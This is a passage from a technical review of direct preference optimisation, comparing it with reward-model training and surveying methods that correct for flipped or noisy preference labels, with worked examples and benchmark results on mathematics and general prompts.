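On Anthropic's helpfulness data, without the added length bias, the differences were small. Distillation with five reward models beat the SFT model in 65.8% of comparisons, against 65.6% for plain distillation and 64.2% for DPO. Compared directly, plain distillation and DPO each won 48.2% of the time. The evidence for distillation is therefore much stronger when the selection of pairs is skewed than in ordinary training.

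### DPO against a separate reward model

RLHF finds the best policy for its reward model, and DPO's policy is the best one for its own implicit reward. Shi and colleagues therefore compare the methods by which one learns the better reward. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, that depends on what the two models can represent.

| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy can express the best policy | Result |
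|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the best policy, and RLHF may not |
| No | No | Either can win |

The three-response example belongs in the second row. Online DPO collects new comparisons of responses from the current policy, but in that situation it doesn't always close the gap, even with a sampling method designed to do so. In the last row, DPO and RLHF tie if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same rewards, but online DPO can then beat both.

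Swamy and colleagues prove a similar equivalence without assuming unlimited data. If the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, and the policy can represent the best DPO solution, then DPO and training against a reward model produce the same policy when both are optimised perfectly. A reward model can't add information about people's preferences beyond what the labels contain.

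They then tested this on summarisation with Pythia models. The policy and the reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint and were trained on the same labels. For the online method, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst with the ordinary DPO loss. Despite the theory, the online method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same as they varied the amount of preference data. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with DPO, without any new human labels.

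Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model needs to learn only what makes a complete response good. A policy also has to learn which early words lead to good endings. Shi and colleagues make this precise with a value for each word, which for the first word of a two-word answer is

$$q^*(\text{first word})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{next word}\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\exp\big(r^*/\beta\big)\Big]$$

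Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 if its second word is "noon" and 0 otherwise. The reference model writes "noon" 80% of the time after "at" and 20% of the time after "around". With β = 1, the value of "at" is 0.86 and the value of "around" is 0.30. The reward model can ignore the first word, but the policy has to learn to prefer "at".

DPO can need more data than learning a reward model first. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers in which only *k* of *d* features affect the first token's reward. A reward model that uses this sparsity can reduce its squared error to about *k* log(*d*)/*n* with *n* comparisons. DPO's error is at least proportional to *d*/*n*, because the policy has to account for the second token too.

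If *d* = 4,096 and *k* = 10, the first figure is about 49 times smaller, ignoring constants. But the paper cites evidence that a real reward model may need 4% to 8% of its features. At 5%, the advantage shrinks to a factor of about 2.4. The fast rate also requires a method that takes a lot of computation. The paper's other method needs less computation, but its guarantee is weaker than DPO's once *n* exceeds about *d*², which is the range covered by the lower bound for DPO. So the theorem shows that a separate reward model can need less data, but doesn't prove that ordinary reward-model training does.

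In experiments by Swamy and colleagues, reward models that scored whole responses ranked new pairs more accurately than models that added up a score for each token. DPO's implicit reward, which also depends on the reference model, was the least accurate. A reward model much smaller than the policy worked about as well as one of the same size, which supports the idea that summaries are easy to judge.

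They then tested tasks where the advantage should disappear. With two-word summaries, online training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. It gave no improvement when the reward measured overlap with a reference summary, a task in which judging requires knowing the answer. Both results fit their explanation, but the first also fits the coverage argument, since far fewer two-word summaries could be missing from the data.

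Coverage alone doesn't explain the other results well. Swamy and colleagues note that in earlier studies, adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on the model's own samples didn't completely close the gap. SimPO, a related method with no reference model, also does well on several benchmarks.

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on a safety dataset with GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters. RLHF beat online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and used the correct reward. When they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model, online DPO won. Separate reward models also learned preferences better than DPO when there were fewer examples. These results match the theory, but the researchers created each limitation on purpose, so the experiments don't show which one matters most in a large model. The differences between the methods also vary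 by task, as a later section describes.

### What would remain with perfect labels

All of these problems can occur even when every label is correct. Careful annotation does not remove the limits on what a model can express or fill the gaps in the data. More labels for the same pairs would help in one respect, because some natural disagreement between annotators keeps the best margins finite. But those labels would fix only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in each pair, so the model could still move most of its probability to responses outside the data.

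Noise makes limited data a bigger problem. Under Im and Li's formula (see the section on flipped labels), a 20% flip rate multiplies the number of examples needed by about 2.8.

With misspecification, noise doesn't always make the result worse. The next table shows the three-response example with 20% of the labels randomly flipped, again with unlimited data and β = 1.

| Comparisons in the data | Expected reward, correct labels | Expected reward, 20% flipped |
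|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of all three | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| 80% middle against worst, 10% each of the others | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Flipped labels weaken every preference, so the model's reward moves less from its starting value of 1.00. This is harmful when the comparisons move the model in the right direction and slightly helpful when they move it in the wrong one. A correction for flipped labels, like those in the next section, would at best restore the rewards in the middle column, which would make the model in the second row worse.

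## Methods that correct for noisy labels

Most methods for noisy labels keep the same preference pairs and change how DPO uses them. The simplest methods assume one known flip rate for the whole dataset. Later ones use the model's margins, or features of each pair, to estimate which labels are wrong.

### One known flip rate

Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the DPO loss on a pair with margin *m*. Swapping the pair's labels would change its loss to ℓ(−m). In 2023 Eric Mitchell, one of the developers of DPO, proposed conservative DPO, which trains on a weighted average of the two. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed subtracting the swapped loss instead. For a flip rate ε below one half, the two losses are

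$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conservative}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.2, conservative DPO gives the loss for the recorded label a weight of 0.8 and the loss for the opposite label a weight of 0.2. Robust DPO uses weights of 1.33 and −0.33, and the negative weight makes the effects of flipped labels cancel on average. Let ℓ(m) be the loss for the correct label and ℓ(−m) the loss for the wrong one. ℓ(m) gets a weight of 1.33 when the recorded label is correct, which is 80% of the time, and −0.33 when it is wrong. Its average weight is therefore 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, while the average weight on ℓ(−m) is 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0. This makes the robust loss on noisy labels unbiased, meaning that its average equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels.

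Conservative DPO doesn't correct for flipped labels. If one response is preferred 90% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped, plain DPO with unlimited data learns a margin of 1.05, instead of the 2.20 it would learn from clean labels. Conservative DPO in effect flips another 20% of the labels, which lowers the margin to 0.59. Robust DPO restores it to 2.20.

When each pair has only one label, the conservative loss has the advantage over the robust loss. Since ℓ(−m) equals ℓ(m) + m, the conservative loss for ε = 0.2 simplifies to ℓ(m) + 0.2m and the robust loss to ℓ(m) − 0.33m. The conservative loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, so a wrong label can pull a pair only that far in the wrong direction. The robust loss keeps falling by at least 0.33 per unit of margin, so a model that can memorise individual pairs will fit wrong labels even faster than under plain DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues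 acknowledge that a flipped pair pushes the model harder in the wrong direction, but expect the correct labels to prevail on average because they are the majority. That works only if similar pairs influence one another enough for the correct labels to outweigh the flipped ones.

The cancellation also makes training noisier. A flip changes a pair's robust loss by m/(1 − 2ε), compared with m for plain DPO. The variance that flips add is therefore 2.8 times as large at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as large at 40%. The same quantity appears in the bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove on robust DPO's suboptimality gap, here measured in expected true reward without the KL penalty:

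$$r^*(\pi^*)-r^*(\hat\pi)\;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{c\,\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\right)$$

Here *d* is the number of trainable parameters, *n* is the number of pairs, and *c* is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the range of possible margins. κ is lower when the reference model's responses cover more of the features that affect reward. To keep the same bound, the number of pairs must grow with the flip rate as in Im and Li's formula.

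The bound applies to log-linear policies, which in practice means training only the last layer of a language model. It also requires the correct flip rate and pairs that cover every direction in feature space. For a full neural network, the related bound on parameter error includes a term that doesn't shrink with more data. The proof assumes the model can express the best policy, so it doesn't cover the misspecification described in the previous section.

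Another option is to use the exact probability of the recorded label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exact}}=-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

Chowdhury and colleagues reject this loss as biased because its average differs from the clean DPO loss. With unlimited data, however, it is lowest at the correct margin, which is 2.20 in the example, so it can still lead to the right model despite this bias.

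Robust DPO was tested by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. The training set had 10,000 pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as plain DPO trained on clean labels. With the noisy labels, plain DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO scored 0.83.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, later ran a similar test with ten random seeds. Robust DPO scored lower than their method, which reached 0.94 with 40% of labels flipped. The training settings may explain the difference, but robust DPO evidently doesn't always recover the clean-label result.

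Nobody knows the true flip rate in Anthropic-HH, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of the assumed rate, ε, and chose 0.1. Robust DPO raised Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51% relative to the SFT model, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

### Giving contradicted labels less weight

ROPO, Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO can be used without knowing the flip rate. Plain DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose labels contradict the model's ranking, whereas these methods reduce that weight when the contradiction is strong. The table shows the weight of a single pair relative to a pair with a margin of zero. A negative margin means that the model ranks the two responses in the opposite order to the label.

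| Loss | Margin −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.96 | 1.76 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.2 | 2.61 | 2.27 | 1 | −0.27 | −0.61 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.2 | 1.58 | 1.46 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Exact probability, ε = 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.005 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.005 |

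ROPO, from Liang and colleagues, adds a second term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROPO}}=\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\big[\ell(m)+\alpha\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The new term, σ(−m), is robust to random label flips because σ(−m) and σ(m) add up to one. Flipping labels at rate ε changes the term's average to ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(−m), which the same model still minimises. However, this term on its own would train the model to treat even a 51% majority preference as certain. This is one reason Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss.

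ROPO also changes the training data. After a round of training, it drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. The model then writes new responses to the prompts from those pairs. ROPO ranks the original responses above the new ones and, for each prompt, adds the resulting pair with the lowest loss to the training data.

ROPO's loss seems to contribute more than its filter, although Liang and colleagues call the filtering the most effective part of the method. When they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels flipped, its win rate was 82.7% with DPO and 86.3% with ROPO's loss alone. Adding the filter raised the win rate to 88.1%, about half the gain from the loss, and adding the new responses as well gave 87.7%.

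Dr. DPO, short for distributionally robust DPO, compares each pair with the rest of the data. As Fujisawa and colleagues state it, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}}=-\beta'\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\big]$$

This multiplies each pair's DPO weight in the gradient by σ(m)^(1/β′), divided by the average of σ(m)^(1/β′) over all pairs. A pair whose label is improbable under the model therefore has less influence than it would in plain DPO. When β′ is very large, the method becomes plain DPO.

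Hölder-DPO, the method that Fujisawa and colleagues propose, replaces the KL divergence behind the DPO loss with a divergence that is less sensitive to outliers. In its final form, the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Hölder}}=-(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(m)^{\gamma}+\gamma\,\sigma(m)^{1+\gamma}$$

They prove that, with their method, a flipped pair's influence on the trained model falls to zero as the contradiction grows, which statisticians call the redescending property. They say that DPO, IPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO and Dr. DPO all lack it. But their formula for Dr. DPO seems to have the property, because σ(m) to the power of 1/β′ also goes to zero. The theoretical gap between their method and Dr. DPO is therefore probably smaller than they claim.

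As training goes on, every loss in the table except conservative DPO gives less weight to pairs where the model agrees with the label. Conservative DPO eventually starts to reduce the margin on these pairs. The new losses differ from plain DPO mainly where the model and the label disagree, which is the left side of the table. At the start of training, every margin is zero, so none of these methods can distinguish a wrong label from a correct one.

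### Cleaning the data before training

Hölder-DPO can also flag suspicious pairs for removal. After training, Fujisawa and colleagues use the probability the model gives each recorded label as a measure of how likely that label is to be correct. They estimate the share of wrong labels with a formula and remove that share of pairs, starting with those whose labels have the lowest probabilities.

This assumes that an accurate model would give flipped labels a probability close to zero. The assumption is reasonable for near-unanimous preferences but not for mild ones, where flipped labels look much like correct ones.

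Detection was nearly perfect on Golden HH, a version of Anthropic-HH in which GPT-4 wrote replacements for poor chosen responses. The responses in these pairs are unusually easy to tell apart. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, even the small Pythia-1B model ranked 98.9% of the pairs correctly after plain DPO on clean labels.

The noise rate was harder to estimate for the film reviews. When 40% of the labels were wrong, the method estimated 24% with the default setting of γ = 2, and its estimates ranged from 24% to 44% as γ varied from 1 to 8. The estimate therefore depends heavily on γ, and developers can't check their choice of γ without knowing the true noise rate.

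Fujisawa and colleagues estimated that about 25% of the labels in the original Anthropic-HH dataset were wrong. Removing the flagged pairs improved every training method they tried, and plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. But in many of the removed pairs, both responses answered a request the model should have refused. These pairs resemble the pairs of bad responses that Yeh and colleagues found in the same dataset. The 25% isn't a reliable estimate of how often annotators made mistakes.

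### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* introduces flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), which uses the exact-probability loss with a separate ε for each pair. A logistic regression predicts ε from the averages and differences of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. After a warm-up, training alternates between this regression and the language model. A pair with ε = 0.5 has no effect on the language model, and a pair with a higher ε pushes it towards the response labelled rejected.

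The regression uses the size of each difference but not its direction. It can learn that labels are unreliable when one response is much longer than the other, but it can't account for whether the annotator picked the longer one. This limits its usefulness with annotators who favour long answers, because their mistakes occur only on pairs where they chose the longer response.

With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B ranked 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly after training with FA-DPO and 65.0% after training with DPO. Its win rate against the SFT model was 68.5% with FA-DPO and 56.1% with DPO. The flips came from a logistic model of the same kind as FA-DPO's, although FA-DPO used only the length features.

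Without added label flips, FA-DPO made little difference to win rate. Pythia-1B scored 66.9% with FA-DPO and 67.0% with DPO on UltraFeedback, and 88.7% with FA-DPO and 87.0% with DPO on Golden HH. FA-DPO clearly helps when the noise has the form it assumes, but the evidence that it helps with real annotators' errors is weak.

### Reversing labels and allowing for ties

Giving a wrong label less weight wastes the information in the pair, because the reversed label would be correct. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), where PLC stands for posterior label correction, therefore treats each label as possibly clean, flipped or a tie. It gives each pair three weights that add up to one and uses them to combine the ordinary DPO loss, the DPO loss with the labels swapped, and a tie loss that is lowest at a margin of zero.

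The weights depend on a standardised margin, which is the pair's margin minus a running average, divided by a running standard deviation. A high value favours the clean state, a low value favours the flipped state, and a value near zero favours a tie. Training begins as plain DPO and gradually introduces the corrections, mainly for pairs where one state clearly dominates.

Subtracting the average margin can make correct labels look flipped. Suppose margins average 2, with a standard deviation of 1. A pair with a margin of 0.5 is 1.5 standard deviations below average, which counts as evidence of a flip even though the model agrees with the label. When Cho and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in one test, the flipped state received 27% of the total weight. With 30% flipped, it received 47%. Some of the excess may come from errors already in the data, and Cho and colleagues caution that the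 weights don't measure how many labels are wrong.

The tie state usually matters much less than the flipped state. On MultiPref, its average weight was 8.1% for pairs with unanimous annotators, 9.0% for diverging pairs and 10.0% for pairs that most annotators called a tie. Removing the tie state lowered PLC-DPO's average win rate on four test sets from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flipped state lowered it to 51.6%. But when Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the training pairs with real ties, whose responses had equal scores, the full method won 68.5% of comparisons against DPO trained on the same data.

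*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO) also reverses labels, but it measures contradiction from a margin of zero. It starts from a model trained with DPO and gives every pair a reliability weight of 1. A pair keeps this weight if the model agrees with its label or contradicts it only mildly, while a stronger contradiction lowers the weight. The pair has no effect at a weight of 0.5, pushes the model towards the rejected response below 0.5, and has its label fully reversed at 0.

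A penalty discourages low weights, but it stops growing below a certain weight, so the weight can still fall to 0 for pairs whose labels the model strongly contradicts. Suppose the model contradicts a label by two standard deviations, the tolerance is one standard deviation, and the penalty stops growing at a weight of 0.5. If the margin stayed the same, the weight would be 0.73 after the first update, then 0.56, 0.26 and 0. In practice the model trains between updates, which could either prevent the reversal or speed it up.

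With 10% to 30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO matched the strongest recent method in the comparison, and its win rate didn't fall as the flip rate rose. It also beat DPO trained on the original, unflipped labels. Undoing the flips could at best restore those labels, so part of the gain must come from something else. The original labels may have contained errors, or the method may strengthen preferences in a way that suits the evaluation.

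### How the methods do in other teams' tests

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the teams that designed the methods. Tests by other teams are one check on it. The next table shows the change in win rate relative to DPO, in percentage points, with 40% of the labels flipped. Fujisawa and colleagues used OASST1, a multilingual set of conversations, and the other two teams used UltraFeedback.

| Test | Robust DPO | Another existing method | The team's own method |
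|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | +0.6 | Conservative DPO, −23.8 | ROPO, +5.0 |
| Liang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | +1.9 | Conservative DPO, +0.1 | ROPO, +12.7 |
| Fujisawa and colleagues, Ministral-8B | −0.6 | Dr. DPO, +2.6 | Hölder-DPO, +5.1 |
| Fujisawa and colleagues, NeMo-12B | −0.3 | Dr. DPO, +1.8 | Hölder-DPO, +4.5 |
| *When Human Preferences Flip*, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.2 | ROPO, −5.9 | FA-DPO, +12.4 |
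| *When Human Preferences Flip*, Mistral-7B | +1.3 | ROPO, +1.0 | FA-DPO, +23.7 |

In every row, the best-performing method is the one proposed by the team that ran the test. Robust DPO is never more than two points from plain DPO, and ROPO's advantage disappears when another team tests it. This may be partly because Liang and colleagues flipped labels at random when they tested ROPO, while in the last two rows the chance of a flip depended on features of the pair.

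Liang and colleagues compared robust DPO with DPO on six combinations of model and dataset. Robust DPO did worse in all six without added label flips and better in all six with 40% of labels flipped. With 20% flipped, it did worse with Mistral and better with Llama. This is consistent with the correction's extra variance outweighing its benefit when labels are fairly clean.

Cho and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons against DPO, and a method they call rDPO came second with 55.5%. They cite Park and colleagues for rDPO in their list of baselines, so it may not be the robust DPO described above. ROPO averaged 59.6% after training on unaltered UltraFeedback, close to PLC-DPO's 60.7%, but it averaged only 46.7% over all 57 combinations.

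A reward model judged those comparisons. When Cho and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge on 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, PLC-DPO won 56.8% of comparisons and ROPO won 56.5%. On the 80 Vicuna prompts, PLC-DPO won 61.3% and ROPO won 55.0%.

The test of PLC-DPO with flipped labels is less precise. It covers the same 80 prompts and one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. PLC-DPO beat DPO trained on clean labels 66.9% of the time when 5% of labels were flipped and 71.3% of the time when 20% were flipped. The extra wrong labels are unlikely to have helped, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

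Tests without added flips are closer to what developers face, although they can't show why a method did better. Liang and colleagues found that ROPO beat DPO by 16 and 22 points on summaries of Reddit posts before they flipped any labels. They take this as a sign that the dataset already had many errors. But ROPO also trains on newly written responses, which could help even if every original label were correct. The CompassDPO tests described earlier also used artificial flips, so they don't settle how well such methods handle ordinary disagreement.

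### When a surprising label is right

Methods that use the model's margins to judge labels can treat a minority preference as an error. They can also remove or reverse a correct label on a hard example, where the model is wrong and has the most to learn. The model then becomes more confident in its original ranking, which makes further corrections of this kind more likely.

Even perfect knowledge of people's preferences wouldn't prevent this. The table shows how many of the labels that go against the majority are flips, assuming 20% of all labels are flipped at random.

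| Share who prefer the better response | Labels against the majority | Share of those labels that are flips |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44% | 27% |
| 75% | 35% | 43% |
| 90% | 26% | 69% |
| 99% | 21% | 96% |

If annotators prefer one response 99% of the time, reversing the labels that favour the other would nearly always be right. But if they prefer it only 60% of the time, almost three quarters of those labels record what the annotator really preferred, and reversing them all would make the preference look unanimous.

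RW-DPO comes with a proof of a related limit on identifying flipped labels. If half the labels were flipped and the true preferences were known, the best possible guess about whether a particular label was flipped would still be wrong 40% of the time when 60% of people prefer one response. Identifying every flip in a large dataset requires reward gaps of about the natural logarithm of the number of pairs. For 10,000 pairs, that gap is 9.2, so 99.99% of people would have to prefer the same response.

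Liang and colleagues recognise some of these risks, noting that filtering could remove a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination if its label were wrong. They add that the DPO part of their loss may help to protect minorities. They write new responses for lost prompts, which keeps the topic but does not restore the annotator's choice between the original two responses. The filter also removes many pairs whose labels were not flipped. In a test with Llama-2-7B, such pairs made up 40% of the fifth with the highest ROPO loss.

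To reduce the risk that the model reinforces its own mistakes, Cho and colleagues keep the reference model fixed, delay corrections until after a warm-up, and limit them when no state clearly dominates. With 20% of labels flipped, a flipped pair had a higher flip weight than an unflipped one 73% of the time. On clean pairs, the flip weight predicted disagreement between the label and an independent reward model with an AUROC of 0.78.

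This is some evidence that the corrections reflect more than the model's own errors. It doesn't resolve the concern about minority views, since a reward model trained on most people's preferences would also rank the minority's preferred responses lower. Larger models may produce better margins, as Cho and colleagues suggest, but that would mainly help with hard examples that have a correct answer.

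RW-DPO leaves labels alone when they contradict only a slight preference of the model, which protects minority choices on those pairs. It protects them less once the model has confidently learned the majority's preference, because the method then cannot distinguish a firm minority preference from a serious labelling error.

Robust DPO does not single out particular pairs, but like any correction for flipped labels, it can treat real differences in taste as noise. Developers could instead send the most surprising pairs to several new annotators and reverse a label only when nearly all of them disagree with it.

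## Reasoning tasks compared with broader prompt sets

When a label in a mathematics dataset looks surprising, developers can check the answer instead of asking new annotators. Taste has little influence on such labels, so mathematics and code can expose faults in DPO that are unrelated to human disagreement. Most of the evidence in the earlier sections came from broader prompts, such as requests for advice or summaries. Readers differ over style on these prompts and many pairs are near ties, so a result from one setting may not hold in the other.

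### What an answer check can settle

Developers usually build preference pairs for mathematics by sampling several solutions to a problem, comparing each final answer with the known one, and pairing a solution that passes with one that fails. For code, they run tests instead of comparing answers.

Such a check covers only the final answer. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, so the solution passes. A checker can also fail a sound solution, for example if it doesn't recognise 0.25 as 1/4.

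These errors don't act like random flips. Suppose a share *a* of the model's solutions are sound, and the checker misjudges a share *f* of both the sound and the unsound ones. The probability that a solution is unsound even though it passed is then

$$P(\text{unsound}\mid\text{passed})=\frac{(1-a)f}{(1-a)f+a(1-f)}$$

With *f* = 5%, this is 5% if half of the model's solutions are sound, but 32% if only a tenth are. The table extends the example to whole pairs, assuming that the checker's errors are independent.

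| Model's sound solutions | Sound over unsound | Both sound | Both unsound | Unsound over sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 32% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 67% | 0.4% | 32% | 0.2% |

The checker rarely reverses a pair, because that takes two errors at once. Its mistakes mostly produce pairs of equal quality. On hard problems, both solutions in such a pair are unsound, and DPO trains the model to favour the one whose mistakes happened to lead to the right number. Robust DPO and similar corrections assume that labels are reversed, so they don't suit this kind of noise. A method that allows for ties, such as PLC-DPO, should suit it better, although the model still doesn't learn from a tie that both solutions are unsound.

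Two solutions to the same problem can also share most of their text, particularly when one is an edited copy of the other. Training with DPO can then make the chosen solution less probable, even if every label is right.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, offer some evidence that labels are more reliable for code than for general prompts. They used a reward model to score the responses in five public DPO datasets. In the four datasets that cover many kinds of prompt, the reward model preferred the chosen response in only 70–80% of pairs. It agreed with the labels more often in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easy to spot. A label that disagrees with the reward model is not necessarily wrong, however. Code labels can also reflect taste, since in some pairs both programs do the same thing and the chosen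 one just has more commentary.

### The same training data, tested on both

Djuhera and colleagues also trained models on each of the five datasets with the same settings. Two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, had first gone through SFT on the same data. The table shows how many points DPO added to their scores, with Llama first. MATH is a set of competition problems, HumanEval tests short programs, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit.

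| DPO dataset | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | +3.3 / +5.6 | +10.6 / +6.9 | +9.3 / +7.8 | +7.9 / +10.0 |
| ORPO | +5.8 / +6.1 | +8.3 / +5.7 | +6.7 / +6.0 | −0.8 / +5.0 |
| UltraFeedback | +2.3 / +3.7 | +6.7 / +3.0 | +3.7 / +3.4 | −0.9 / +7.7 |
| HelpSteer | +0.7 / +0.6 | +2.8 / +1.5 | +1.2 / +3.6 | +1.5 / +2.1 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | +0.2 / +1.0 | +3.0 / +0.1 | +12.8 / +11.9 | −2.6 / +3.0 |

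Both mathematics scores rose in every case, though some gains were slight. UltraFeedback helped even though about half of its prompts are requests for information, so DPO on general prompts doesn't have to harm reasoning. Instruction following improved for Qwen on all five datasets but got worse for Llama on three.

The datasets differ in both size and subject, so it is hard to say why one works better than another. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the number of mathematics pairs matters more than their share, because ORPO has the larger share (29% against 17%) but TuluDPO gives better results. TuluDPO did better on MATH, but ORPO did better on GSM8K with both models. The paper also gives TuluDPO's share as 5.3% elsewhere, so the argument rests on an uncertain figure.

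They then built a mixture from all five datasets, keeping good prompts and pairs whose labels the reward model agreed with. Compared with TuluDPO, the first version raised Qwen's MATH score from 43.1 to 47.6 but lowered Llama's from 22.7 to 21.2, and both models did worse on HumanEval and IFEval. If noisy labels were the main problem, the mixture should have helped both models on all three benchmarks.

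Djuhera and colleagues concluded that the filter had removed too many useful examples, so they added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, then 3,000 pairs for reasoning and information requests. The final mixture of 190,000 pairs is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and beat it on all four tests with both models. Cleaning a dataset can change which tasks it covers, and a benchmark score doesn't separate the effect of cleaner data from the effect of different task coverage.

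### When chat training lowers a mathematics score

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Triple Preference Optimization*, report both gains and losses on GSM8K after DPO on general prompts. In their first set-up, they trained the pre-trained Llama-3-8B with SFT on the best responses in UltraFeedback, then with DPO on pairs of lower-rated responses. DPO raised the GSM8K score at all four dataset sizes, for instance from 27.7 to 36.7 with 10,000 examples and from 39.2 to 45.1 with 40,000.

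The second set-up started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained extensively to follow instructions. DPO lowered its GSM8K score from 68.7 to 54.5. The next table compares DPO with other preference methods. In Arena-Hard, GPT-4o compares the model's answers to difficult prompts with those of an older version of GPT-4.

| Method | GSM8K | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.5 | 40.9 |
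| IPO | 56.3 | 40.1 |
| SimPO | 55.6 | 35.1 |
| CPO | 67.8 | 35.6 |
| ORPO | 63.4 | 34.8 |
| KTO | 66.4 | 34.7 |
| SLiC-HF | 68.2 | 28.6 |

DPO and IPO did best on Arena-Hard and were among the worst on GSM8K. The two sets of scores may come from different models, so the contrast may not reflect a trade-off between chat and reasoning. Saeidi and colleagues took the GSM8K scores from the paper that introduced SimPO, but measured Arena-Hard themselves on the latest models that SimPO's developers had released.

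CPO and ORPO (here a training method, not the dataset of the same name) include an SFT term, which may be why they kept more of the original GSM8K score. The term can't be the only protection, because KTO doesn't have one and lost little. It also doesn't always work as intended. Saeidi and colleagues found that chosen responses became less probable under CPO despite the SFT term, whereas Razin and colleagues found that adding an SFT term to DPO made them more probable.

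The 14-point fall after DPO could also overstate the loss of mathematical ability. GSM8K gives no credit for a correct answer that the scoring program can't find. In the work on Selective DPO, a change in answer format caused part of a similar fall. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, barely changed (67.1 before DPO and 67.3 after).

The contrast between the two set-ups has several possible causes. The second started with a stronger model and used different preference pairs, whose responses all came from one model and were ranked by the reward model ArmoRM instead of GPT-4. The starting model alone can make a large difference. Saeidi and colleagues used the same 10,000 preference pairs throughout and varied only the amount of earlier SFT data. After DPO, the GSM8K score was 36.7 with 10,000 SFT examples, 49.8 with 20,000 and 46.8 with 40,000.

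Triple preference optimisation (TPO), the method the paper proposes, trains on three responses per prompt. It contrasts a chosen response with a rejected one, without a reference model, and adds an SFT term for a third, "gold" response that ranks above both:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)\Big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{gold}}\mid x)\big]$$

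The constant α sets the weight of the SFT term. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 77 to 78 on GSM8K after TPO, up from 68.7. Some of this gain may come from a different test procedure, since the earlier score also comes from the SimPO paper.

A variant called TPO-L divides each log-probability by the response's length and requires the chosen response to score higher than the rejected one by a fixed margin. With the same training data, raising this margin greatly improved GSM8K scores but sharply lowered Arena-Hard scores. Developers who tune on only one of these tests could therefore choose a setting that does badly on the other.

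### Swapped labels, scored on both

To test robustness to wrong labels, Saeidi and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in half of the 40,000 UltraFeedback pairs, then in all of them, leaving the gold responses unchanged. The benchmarks MixEval-Hard, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K all have known answers.

| Test | SFT model | DPO, 0% / 50% / 100% swapped | TPO, 0% / 50% / 100% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
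| GSM8K | 39.2 | 45.1 / 38.3 / 0.0 | 51.2 / 46.6 / 42.3 |
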